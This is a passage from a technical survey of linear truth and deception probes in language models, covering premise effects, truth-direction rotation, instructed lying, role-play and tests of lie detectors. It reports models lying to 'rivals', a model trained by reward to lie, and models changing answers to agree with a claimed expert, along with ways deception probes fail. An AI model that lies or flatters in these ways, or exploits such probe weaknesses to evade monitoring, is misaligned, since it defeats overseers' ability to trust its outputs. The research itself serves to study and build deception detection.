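Training with premises lowers $E_1$ and $E_2$ in three of the four comparisons in the table and hardly changes them in the fourth. Part of the improvement comes from dividing by a larger premise effect. On EntailmentBank in the 7B model, the gap between entailed and contradicted hypotheses after affirmed premises widened from 0.54 to 0.82 when the probe was trained with premises. If the premise effect grew in proportion, $E_2$ would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.59 even if the response to unrelated premises had stayed the same, and it fell to 0.58. The same rough calculation suggests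 that the absolute response to irrelevant text fell in the 13B model on EntailmentBank but rose on SNLI in both models. Training with premises seems to make probes more sensitive to context in general, and most of all to relevant context.

### Negated premises and instruction tuning

Probes also treat negated premises differently on the two datasets. On EntailmentBank, the probes trained with premises have a low $E_3$ and a high $E_4$, as one would expect of a conditional belief. On SNLI, the pattern reverses. In the 13B model, entailed hypotheses average 0.96 when the text calls the description correct and 0.88 when it calls the description incorrect.

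On SNLI, the probe probably responds mostly to whether the hypothesis matches the description and gives too little weight to the word "incorrect". The scores also fit a marginal belief, in which the model relies on its own view of the premise, but this is hard to accept because the model can't see the picture and has nothing on which to base a view. An incorrect description needn't be false in every part, so there could still be wet children in the picture, but this alone would hardly justify a score of 0.88. A low $E_4$ is therefore better evidence of sound judgement on EntailmentBank, where the model may know the facts, than on SNLI.

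Schouten and colleagues compared $E_3$ and $E_4$ in OLMo before and after instruction tuning, using EntailmentBank probes trained without premises. In the later layers, the tuned model leaned more towards $E_4$ errors, so it mattered more whether the text called the premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. This seems plausible for a model trained to work with whatever its users tell it, but the evidence comes from one pair of 7B models and one dataset.

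A probe can have low error scores and still have true and false reversed, because replacing every score $p$ with $1-p$ leaves $E_1$ to $E_4$ unchanged. The CCS loss has the same limitation. In the 13B model on SNLI, the CCR probe trained without premises had its lowest overall errors at layer 20, where its accuracy was 12%.

### Reasons why irrelevant text might count

$E_1$ and $E_2$ measure real mistakes only to the extent that the added text is irrelevant. The unrelated premises in EntailmentBank are facts that a ranking had marked as potentially relevant but annotators left out of the supporting argument. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of them is "Clouds / dusts block visible light." A reader could reasonably take this as a hint, so $E_2$ probably overstates the error on that dataset. This objection doesn't apply to scrambled letters or to SNLI, where the prompt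 attributes the description to an unrelated picture and $E_2$ is still 0.72 or more in the table.

Unrelated text may also contain information that helps the model predict the next word. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model that learned to separate true from false statements because this helped it predict its training text, in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false with false. If large models do something similar, a false sentence about one subject could lower the score of a sentence about another, because it suggests that the source is unreliable. The score would then reflect a sensible estimate of how trustworthy the text is, but it would still be wrong as a judgement of the second sentence. Schouten and colleagues' error scores can't test this explanation because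 they use only the size of the shift, not its direction. One could test it by checking whether unrelated false premises lower the scores of later sentences and unrelated true ones raise them.

The probe may instead measure how well a sentence fits the text before it, rather than whether it is true. An entailed hypothesis fits well, and a contradicted one fits badly. Schouten and colleagues argue that a feature that merely correlates with truth should not produce coherent scores. That argument is reasonable for a feature like sentence length but much weaker for fit, because a sentence that follows from the previous one is both more coherent with it and more likely to come next. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same concern about its own probes. In that study, the direction separating falsehoods believed in a given era from other falsehoods was nearly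 perpendicular to the truth direction. This is evidence against a simple confusion of truth with plausibility in that study, but the confusion could still occur when a hypothesis comes directly after its premise.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

The results so far show only that the text of the premise changes the score of the hypothesis. To test whether the model uses the premise's own position along the truth direction, Schouten and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the activations. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2 13B, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, moving affirmed premises towards "false" and negated premises towards "true". The size of the shift was the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then scored the hypothesis with the same direction.

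Moving affirmed premises towards "false" lowered the scores of entailed hypotheses and raised those of contradicted ones. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. The mass-mean and CCR directions had larger effects than the logistic regression direction, although logistic regression was usually the most accurate probe.

The hypotheses moved in opposite ways depending on how they related to the premise. If the model had simply copied part of the altered premise into the activations of later words, all the hypotheses would have moved the same way. This is good evidence that the model combines the premise's position along this direction with the relation between the two sentences, so the direction plays a causal part in how the model draws inferences from context.

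However, the direction appears to account for only part of the effect. For the mass-mean probe at layer 17, changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowers the average score of entailed hypotheses by 28 points, from 0.86 to 0.58. The intervention's ten-point change is well under half of that, though the comparison is rough because the intervention covered different layers. The rest of the effect may come through other directions or through words that the researchers did not alter. The direction could also represent something close to truth, such as whether the text endorses a claim, in which case moving it would have the same effect. The experiment measured a probe's score, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers would change.

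### Conversations and stories

In ordinary use, a statement often follows a long conversation, and it is less obvious which changes in context should move the probe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic-regression probe to basic factual questions in Gemma 3 27B, then applied it after conversations the model had not written. To keep the probe from following whatever answer the model had been told to give, they included prompts in the probe's training data that announced an "opposite day" and asked for false answers.

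In one conversation, the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally to call itself a god. Afterward, the scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the scores for questions about chakras reversed, with false answers rated as more factual than true ones. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 99% to 95% on the general questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions.

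The probe therefore distinguished relevant from irrelevant context quite well, but it's doubtful that it should have moved at all. The conversation contained claims about chakras but no evidence for them. The reversal is correct if we want a conditional belief that treats whatever is in the text as true, but it is a serious error if we want to know what is true in the world. A conversation about whether the model is conscious produced a similar reversal, which is harder to judge because the right answers are disputed.

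Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its scores for related questions barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. The content of the text therefore can't be the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model adjusts its representations to the role it is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. They tested only a small number of conversations. They also read the activations after the answer had been given, so they could not directly check whether these representations cause the model's answers.

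Both this study and the intervention on premises track scores along a fixed direction. Scores can also change because the direction itself rotates, which Adarsh and colleagues find happens more when the context contradicts what the model has learned.

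## How added context changes the truth direction

When added context reverses a probe's score, the statement's representation may have moved along an unchanged truth direction, as was assumed in the premise experiments, or the direction that separates true statements from false ones may have changed. As with changes of wording, retraining the probe can fix the failure only if the direction has changed.

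### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the context calls for the model to assert the statement and −2 if it doesn't. In an ordinary context the model should assert what is true, so the two coordinates have the same sign. An instruction to lie flips the sign of the second coordinate but doesn't change the first. The table gives the scores that three linear probes assign to a true and a false statement.

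| Context | True statement | False statement | Probe along (1, 2) | Probe along (1, −2) | Probe along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 5 and −5 | −3 and 3 | 1 and −1 |
| Instruction to lie | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | −3 and 3 | 5 and −5 | 1 and −1 |

A mass-mean probe trained in the ordinary context points along (1, 2) and misclassifies every statement when the model is instructed to lie. A probe retrained under that instruction points along (1, −2) and classifies every statement correctly. Training on both contexts gives (1, 0), which works in both. The instruction turns the truth vector, the difference between the true and false activations, by 127°, but the coordinate that represents truth doesn't change.

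Suppose instead that the context is evidence against one true statement, and that statement's activation moves from (1, 2) to (−1, −2), lowering its score from 5 to −5. Its activation is now the same as a false statement's, so no new probe could tell the two apart. The old probe still correctly classifies all the statements whose activations haven't moved. To distinguish this case from the previous one, one can retrain the probe in the new context with correct labels and test the old probe on statements about unrelated subjects.

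### Measuring the angle and length of the truth vector

Adarsh and colleagues measured how the truth vector changes when a relevant passage comes before a statement. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or to refute the statement, with or without the passage. The dataset's label determines which of the two completions counts as true. At layer $l$, the truth vector of statement $k$ is the difference between the two activations:

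$$v_k^{(l)}=a_{k,\text{True}}^{(l)}-a_{k,\text{False}}^{(l)}$$

Writing $v_{k,c}$ for the vector with context and $v_{k,nc}$ for the one without, they compute an angle and a relative magnitude,

$$\theta_k=\arccos\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{rm}_k=\frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}$$

and average both over statements. The two measures belong together. A fixed probe pointing along $v_{k,nc}$ separates the true and false activations in the new context by $\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\cos\theta_k$. A longer vector can therefore make up for a turn of less than 90°, while beyond 90° it makes the reversal worse.

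These measures are less informative about truth than their names suggest. Let $d_k$ be the activation for "support" minus the activation for "refute", and let $y_k$ be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Then $v_k=y_k d_k$ both with and without context, so $y_k$ cancels in both formulas. The results would be the same if every truth label in the datasets were wrong. The study tracks how context changes the representation of the side the model has to argue for, which corresponds more closely to the second coordinate in the example than to the first.

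Averaging the angles over single statements can also overstate how much context affects a probe. Suppose every truth vector is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part specific to the statement. If context replaces the specific part with an unrelated one and leaves the shared part alone, each vector turns by 60°. A probe trained on many statements would mostly follow the shared part, so its direction would change much less.

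### Results by layer and by kind of context

The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, all tuned to follow instructions. The passages were fact-checks, film synopses, legal bills, company descriptions, and texts written to agree or disagree with what models typically learn in training.

In the early layers, the truth vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular. The angle between them began to fall around layer 9 in Llama and Mistral and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it was smallest at layers 20 to 25. It never reached zero, and after this low point it mostly stayed level. However, it rose again in three of the four models when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, and also on political fact-checks.

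The truth vector was usually longest, relative to its length without context, in the middle layers. In the last layer, Llama's average relative magnitude was above 1 on all eight datasets and significantly above 1 on seven, but Mistral's was significantly above 1 on only three. Relative magnitude compares squared lengths, so the highest average, 1.34, corresponds to a vector only about 16% longer.

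To test whether relevance matters, Adarsh and colleagues replaced the passages with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs, or passages belonging to other statements in the same dataset. The mismatched passages from the same dataset are probably the best control, because they are similar in style to the relevant ones but don't match the statement. The table shows the last-layer result for the relevant passage minus the result for a mismatched one.

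| Model | Contradicting passage: angle | Contradicting passage: relative magnitude | Agreeing passage: angle | Agreeing passage: relative magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0° | 0.21 | −10.3° | 0.38 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5° | −0.03 | 0.1° | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8° | 0.09 | −9.1° | 0.14 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0° | 0.23 | −1.8° | 0.15 |

The researchers conclude that the relevance of the context mainly affects the vector's angle in larger models and its magnitude in smaller ones, perhaps because smaller models have fewer dimensions for separating contexts. The four models come from four different families, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences. Judging from the table, agreement also seems to matter at least as much as relevance. In Llama, a contradicting passage turned the vector more than a mismatched one did, and an agreeing passage turned it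 less. These figures cover only the statements for which the model followed all four instructions. With an agreeing passage, Llama followed the instructions only 41% of the time.

A large angle doesn't by itself show that a probe will fail. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose a measure that predicts failure better. For two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations, it is

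$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The new measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, whereas an ordinary cosine gives them full weight. In Llama-3.3-70B, the data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The new measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because a probe whose scores correlate with those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too.

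### Reversals during a conversation

In the conversation experiments from the previous section, Lampinen and colleagues followed a fixed direction. To summarise how well it separates the two answers to each yes/no question, they add up a margin over questions,

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the non-factual one. A negative margin means that the probe has true and false reversed.

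They first fitted a direction to questions with no earlier context and then announced an "opposite day". The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after two worked examples of false answers. The accuracy of Gemma 3 27B's own answers to general questions fell from 99% to 12%. This reversal resembles the one in the two-dimensional example, and they used the same remedy of adding opposite-day prompts to the training data. The resulting direction is the one that still reversed on chakras and consciousness.

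The reversals appeared as soon as factuality became readable, at about layers 24 to 26, and lasted through the later layers. The researchers chose the layer for their main results partly by how well the probe did on general questions after the conversations, which favours layers where the probe stays accurate on those questions. However, the contrast between general and topical questions was similar at other layers. Reversals were somewhat weaker in Gemma's 12B version, and the 4B version showed little change. The 4B version may make less use of a long conversation, so it isn't necessarily more robust.

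When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma instead of replaying a script, they got similar reversals. They also extended the chakra conversation with a scripted exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier answers. The topical scores moved back towards the correct answers, but the margin stayed negative. Scores for general questions unexpectedly became less well separated, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

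CCS was less reliable than the supervised probe. The researchers kept the 70 of 100 CCS runs that were at least 90% accurate on held-out general questions. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on general questions.

Because scores on general questions stayed steady, the supervised probe's direction can't have rotated wholesale. For the chakra questions, a fixed direction can't show whether the information about truth is gone or is now readable only along another direction. A separate experiment suggests that more changed than the position of a few statements. In the activations just before the answer, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to say "Yes" when they added it. Adding the same direction made "Yes" less likely after the chakra conversation but still made it more likely after the consciousness conversation.

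### Instructions to lie

An instruction to lie is a simpler change of context, because it gives no new evidence about the statement. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements was 97% under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Other models complied less, and Mistral-7B was still 92% accurate when told to deceive.

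Long and colleagues report that deceptive instructions shift the internal representation, most strongly in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. They measured the shift by comparing average features between instructions, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. But these averages combine true and false statements, so a shift may show only that the model represents being told to lie, not that the truth direction has turned. The study's linear probes don't settle this either, because they were trained to predict the instructed output. If that output is the opposite of the truth, the same probe with its sign reversed detects truth.

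*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained on ally trials could be detecting either. On rival trials they are opposites, so that probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

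Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals in 80% of trials when instructed to play this game. A probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.015 for the true bit on rival trials, while one trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROCs were 0.019 and 1.000. The truth was perfectly readable along a different direction, so the near-zero AUROCs aren't evidence that the models had hidden or lost it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating the two targets.

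Retraining a probe can make the truth direction appear to reverse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to lie. A probe trained on ally trials under one version and applied to rival trials under the other 14 had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes retrained for each version, also only on ally trials, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one version, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe 0.080 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Retraining is therefore a reliable check only if the new training data include cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

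One weakness of the game is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe trained on both kinds of trial then stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes copying unlikely. But in a Gemma model trained by reward to lie, a direction learned on the stated bit fell to an AUROC of 0.282 on the inferred one, so a direction that works for one kind of lying doesn't necessarily represent truth in general.

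Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary facts in Llama-3.3-70B. They put true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements almost completely failed on these, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained under the instruction had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

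The same probes also did poorly when a user who claimed to be an expert stated a wrong answer and the model changed its answer to match. Part of this failure comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on these cases in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Assumption, character or correlated feature

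Researchers have three main explanations for these reversals. The model may assume the context is true, so its representation of the facts really changes. It may represent the view of a character it is playing while keeping its own assessment elsewhere. Or the probe may have been detecting something that correlates with truth in its training data all along, such as whether an answer does what the prompt asks, rather than truth itself.

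von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer the most direct test so far. They prompted models to play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected their false answers along with the true answers that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. A probe could separate these by detecting the character's prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's prompt.

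They then set truth against one possible substitute at a time:

- **Likelihood:** worked examples reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but no instruction tells it to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

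A probe that follows the substitute instead of the truth should have an AUROC near 0. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B and describes each probe by its training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
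| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four probes come from earlier work, and none of them tracks the character's private belief. In the last test, all four rank answers mostly by compliance. The researchers developed the fifth probe themselves, and its training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so truth and compliance conflict. Its perfect score on compliance is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the characters is more informative because its training data included no such characters. In these cases, the facts remained readable while the model played a character who denied them. This favours the third explanation for many earlier failures.

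But compliance and likelihood can't be the only correlated features. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" passed all three substitute tests almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. The tests also used single questions, so they may not explain what happens over a long conversation. Opposite day reverses the relation of both compliance and likelihood to truth, so Lampinen and colleagues' direction should already have been fairly robust to them. The direction still reversed on chakras.

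The missing experiment for conversations is to train a new probe, with correct labels, on general questions and half of the topical ones, posed both before and after the conversation. If this probe ranked the remaining topical answers correctly, and did so again after a different conversation, the original probe must have tracked either a feature correlated with truth or the character's view. If no such probe worked, the model would more likely have come to represent the conversation's claims as true.

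Changing who answers would then help to distinguish an assumption the model has adopted from a character's view. An assumption should affect every speaker's answers, while a character's view should affect only that character's. In the argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung with the speaker, which suggests a character's view, although the right answers there are disputed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* separates falsehoods believed in a character's era from other falsehoods, and this distinction could also help. Only the first kind should look more true if the model represents the character's view, but both kinds should if the context has merely made false answers acceptable.

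## How readings from several prompts can be combined

Averaging over prompts can mean several operations, which differ in what is averaged and in how many times the language model is run. Those runs account for nearly all of the compute. The table gives the number of runs for $k$ templates and $n$ training statements. Methods that use contrast pairs need twice as many.

| Operation | Procedure | Training runs | Runs per new statement |
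|---|---|---|---|
| Average the accuracies | Test the probe under each template and report the mean | $n$ | 1 (but $k$ per test statement) |
| Train jointly | Subtract each template's mean activation, pool all the texts and fit one probe | $kn$ | 1 |
| Average the directions | Fit one probe per template and average their directions | $kn$ | 1 |
| Average the activations | Put the statement into every template, average the activations and apply the probe once | $n$ to $kn$ | $k$ |
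| Average the scores | Put the statement into every template, score each activation and average the scores | $n$ to $kn$ | $k$ |

### What each operation changes

Averaging a probe's accuracy over several templates changes the reported figure without changing the probe. The probe in the earlier example has a mean accuracy of 75% over four templates, but anyone who uses the worst template still gets 60%. Burns and colleagues report such means, which require about 180,000 texts per model, counting both answers to every question under every template.

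Joint training changes the detector by producing one direction that has to work for every template. A new statement then needs only one run, provided that the mean activation for its template is already known. However, subtracting that mean doesn't correct for a change in the truth direction. Cluster normalisation has a similar limit. In the algebra that Laurito and colleagues give for it, normalising each group separately leaves a term for the interaction between truth and the group's own feature.

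Probe directions need a common length before they are averaged, or the probe with the largest weights dominates. They also need a common sign, or CCS directions can cancel. The average also depends on the mix of templates. As a simplified version of what Poulis and colleagues found, suppose the directions for four question templates are identical and the direction for bare statements is perpendicular to them. The average of all five has a cosine of $4/\sqrt{17}\approx0.97$ with the question direction but only 0.24 with the statement direction.

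For linear probes, averaging directions is the same as applying all the probes to one activation and averaging their raw scores:

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j^{T}h=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\Big)^{T}h$$

Canavan and colleagues tested weighted versions of this, combining 128 or 256 random probes or principal components on a single prompt. One version gave a probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy labelled dataset. Such an ensemble may find a better direction, but it uses only one activation, so it can't average out an error that the prompt's wording introduced into that activation.

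Averaging can also blend probes that detect different things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the best single deception probe on average raised mean AUROC by 0.032 over a standard probe, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results.

When one linear probe reads every template, averaging activations and averaging raw scores give identical results. Averaging the probabilities that the sigmoid produces from those scores can give a different result. Raw scores of 6, −2 and −2 have a mean of 0.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66. Converting them first gives 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, with a mean of 0.41, which changes the verdict from true to false. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of one extreme score. Whichever method is used, the activations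 should come from corresponding tokens. Jayabahu recommends choosing token positions with the template in mind, because counting a fixed number of tokens from the end can pick out different parts of different chat templates.

### Averaging over layers and tokens

Some methods average within a single prompt. *HalluTracer* (2026) averages a probe's scores over a model's layers. This needs no extra runs, since one run computes every layer, but they all process the same wording.

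Deception probes often average scores over the tokens of a response, which can make them more sensitive to its format. Suppose only the last four tokens of a 40-token response indicate whether it is deceptive, each scoring 1 if it is deceptive and −1 if it is honest. Averaging those four gives a gap of 2 between deceptive and honest responses, while averaging all 40 reduces the gap to 0.2. If a multiple-choice layout adds 0.5 to the scores of 20 other tokens, it raises the full average by 0.25, which is more than the gap.

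In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, putting responses into a fixed answer sentence raised AUROC by about 0.2 for a probe that averaged the whole response and lowered it by about 0.2 for one that averaged only the last four tokens. So the choice of tokens can reverse the effect of a format change, although the experiment doesn't show that longer averages are always more sensitive. The fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so format was not the only thing that changed.

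The choice of tokens may matter less in other settings. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice among five ways of selecting tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in AUROC in Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B. But even if it explains little of the variance across many probes, it could still have a large effect when the format changes between training and use.

### How much averaging can reduce the error

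Write a statement's score under template $j$ as $t+\varepsilon_j$, where $t$ is the score it should get and $\varepsilon_j$ is the error. Suppose that every error has variance $\sigma^2$ (here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, not the sigmoid) and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error then contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j\Big)=\frac{1}{k^2}\big[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big]$$

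When $\rho$ isn't negative, we can think of each error as a part common to all templates, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, plus a part specific to one template. Averaging divides the variance of the specific part by $k$ and doesn't affect the common part.

With $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, nine prompts give a variance of $0.5+0.5/9\approx0.556$. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.75, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. The table gives the standard deviation for other correlations.

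| Prompts | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

If true statements should score 1 and false ones −1, and the errors are normally distributed, one prompt gives an accuracy of 84%. With $\rho=0.5$, nine prompts give 91% and an unlimited number gives 92%. If the errors were independent, nine prompts would give 99.9%.

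Researchers should estimate $\rho$ separately for true and false statements. Scores from two templates also correlate because both depend on whether the statement is true. In this example, the correlation over all statements would be 0.75, although the errors correlate at only 0.5.

The part of a reading that is specific to a template can be small. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares five versions of each TruthfulQA answer in Qwen2-7B, most of them with a short opening such as "Simply put". In the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers, the variance was 243 between versions of the same answer and 4,224 between correct and incorrect answers. Wording therefore accounts for about 5% of the two combined, so averaging over such openings would remove little.

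The formula also assumes that the probe works equally well under every template. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction trained on one wording of TruthfulQA questions was almost perfect on that wording, but its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on three kinds of paraphrase in all five models. If nine paraphrases each gave 0.59, with normal errors and $\rho=0.5$, averaging them would raise AUROC only to about 0.62. Even if the errors were independent, it would reach only about 0.75. A probe this dependent on wording probably needs more varied training data before averaging is worthwhile.

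### Why a shared misleading feature survives

Suppose that truth adds 1 or −1 to a statement's score, and that an unrelated feature adds 1.5 or −1.5 in every template. This could happen if every template included Alice's opinion. Suppose each template also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The effects of truth and the feature have opposite signs on half of the statements, and on those the score has the wrong sign on average.

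When the feature and truth disagree, one template gets 31% of statements right. It gets 99% of the others right, for an overall accuracy of 65%. Averaging over nine templates reduces the noise to a third, but accuracy falls to 7% on the statements where the two disagree and to 53% overall. The variance of the error still falls from 3.25 to 2.36, as the formula predicts. Accuracy falls because the noise had sometimes pushed a score back to the correct side of zero by chance, and averaging removes most of those corrections. If the feature added only 0.5, truth would outweigh it and averaging would raise accuracy from 81% to 97%.

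Per-template normalisation doesn't help here, because the feature varies between statements within each template. Training CCS on more templates doesn't rule out a probe that follows the feature either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for any yes/no feature of the question, there is a probe that follows it and has zero loss. If the feature stays the same when the wording changes, that probe has zero loss under every template, so its average loss is also zero.

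Averaging can cancel the feature if one deliberately varies it across prompts. For example, one could score each statement once with Alice agreeing and once with her disagreeing. If her opinion adds equal and opposite amounts to the two scores, its effect disappears from their mean. But this works only for features someone has thought to vary, and the cancellation may be incomplete. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on language models as judges that is unrelated to the probing method of the same name, averages scores over eight orderings of the candidates. This raised a measure of stability to 0.78, but the paper notes that it does not make the judge's scores independent of order.

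### VINC-S: training for paraphrase invariance

Another approach is to train a probe that responds less to wording. In 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and other institutions developed VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision). It builds on PCA on contrast pairs, a method that finds a direction where the two halves of each pair differ a lot. VINC-S splits this goal into separate terms and adds two more.

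Take $n$ propositions, each in $k$ paraphrases. Let $X_i^{+}$ contain the activations of all the paraphrases of proposition $i$ and $X_i^{-}$ those of its negation. Averaging over paraphrases gives one centroid for each proposition and one for each negation, and $\bar X^{+}$ and $\bar X^{-}$ collect these. The four terms are:

$$A_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{+})+\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{-})$$

$$A_{\text{inv}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^{+})+\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^{-})\big]$$

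$$A_{\text{neg}}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{+},\bar X^{-})-\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{-},\bar X^{+})$$

$$A_{\text{sup}}=\mathrm{Cov}\big([\bar x_T\;\;\bar x_F]\big)$$

The variance term favours directions that give different propositions very different scores. The invariance term penalises directions that give paraphrases of one proposition different scores. The negative-covariance term favours directions that give a proposition and its negation opposite scores. The supervision term uses labels to favour directions that separate the average activation for true propositions, $\bar x_T$, from the average for false ones, $\bar x_F$.

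VINC-S looks for the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$w^{T}Aw,\qquad A=\alpha A_{\text{var}}+\beta A_{\text{inv}}+\gamma A_{\text{neg}}+\delta A_{\text{sup}}$$

where the researchers choose the non-negative weights. Setting the derivative of $w^{T}Aw-\lambda(w^{T}w-1)$ to zero gives $Aw=\lambda w$, so $w$ must be an eigenvector of $A$. The objective then equals $\lambda$, and the solution is the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue. CCS has no such closed form. Burns and colleagues started it from ten random points and kept the run with the lowest loss. VINC-S needs no restarts, although it still needs labelled examples to decide which end of $w$ means "true".

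As an example, suppose the activations contain three perpendicular, uncorrelated features: truth, a feature of the wording and a feature of the content (such as political leaning). All three take opposite values on the two halves of a pair. The table gives the value of each term along each feature.

| Feature | Variance | Negative covariance | Invariance | Sum without invariance | Sum with invariance |
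|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Wording | 2.88 | 2.88 | −3.00 | 5.76 | 2.76 |
| Content | 2.42 | 2.42 | −0.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

PCA would select the wording feature. Adding the invariance term with a weight of 1 rules that feature out, but the method then selects the content feature, because it is as stable across paraphrases as truth is. Selecting truth requires labels. If the supervision term is 1 along truth and 0 along the other features, the method selects truth once $\delta$ exceeds 0.84.

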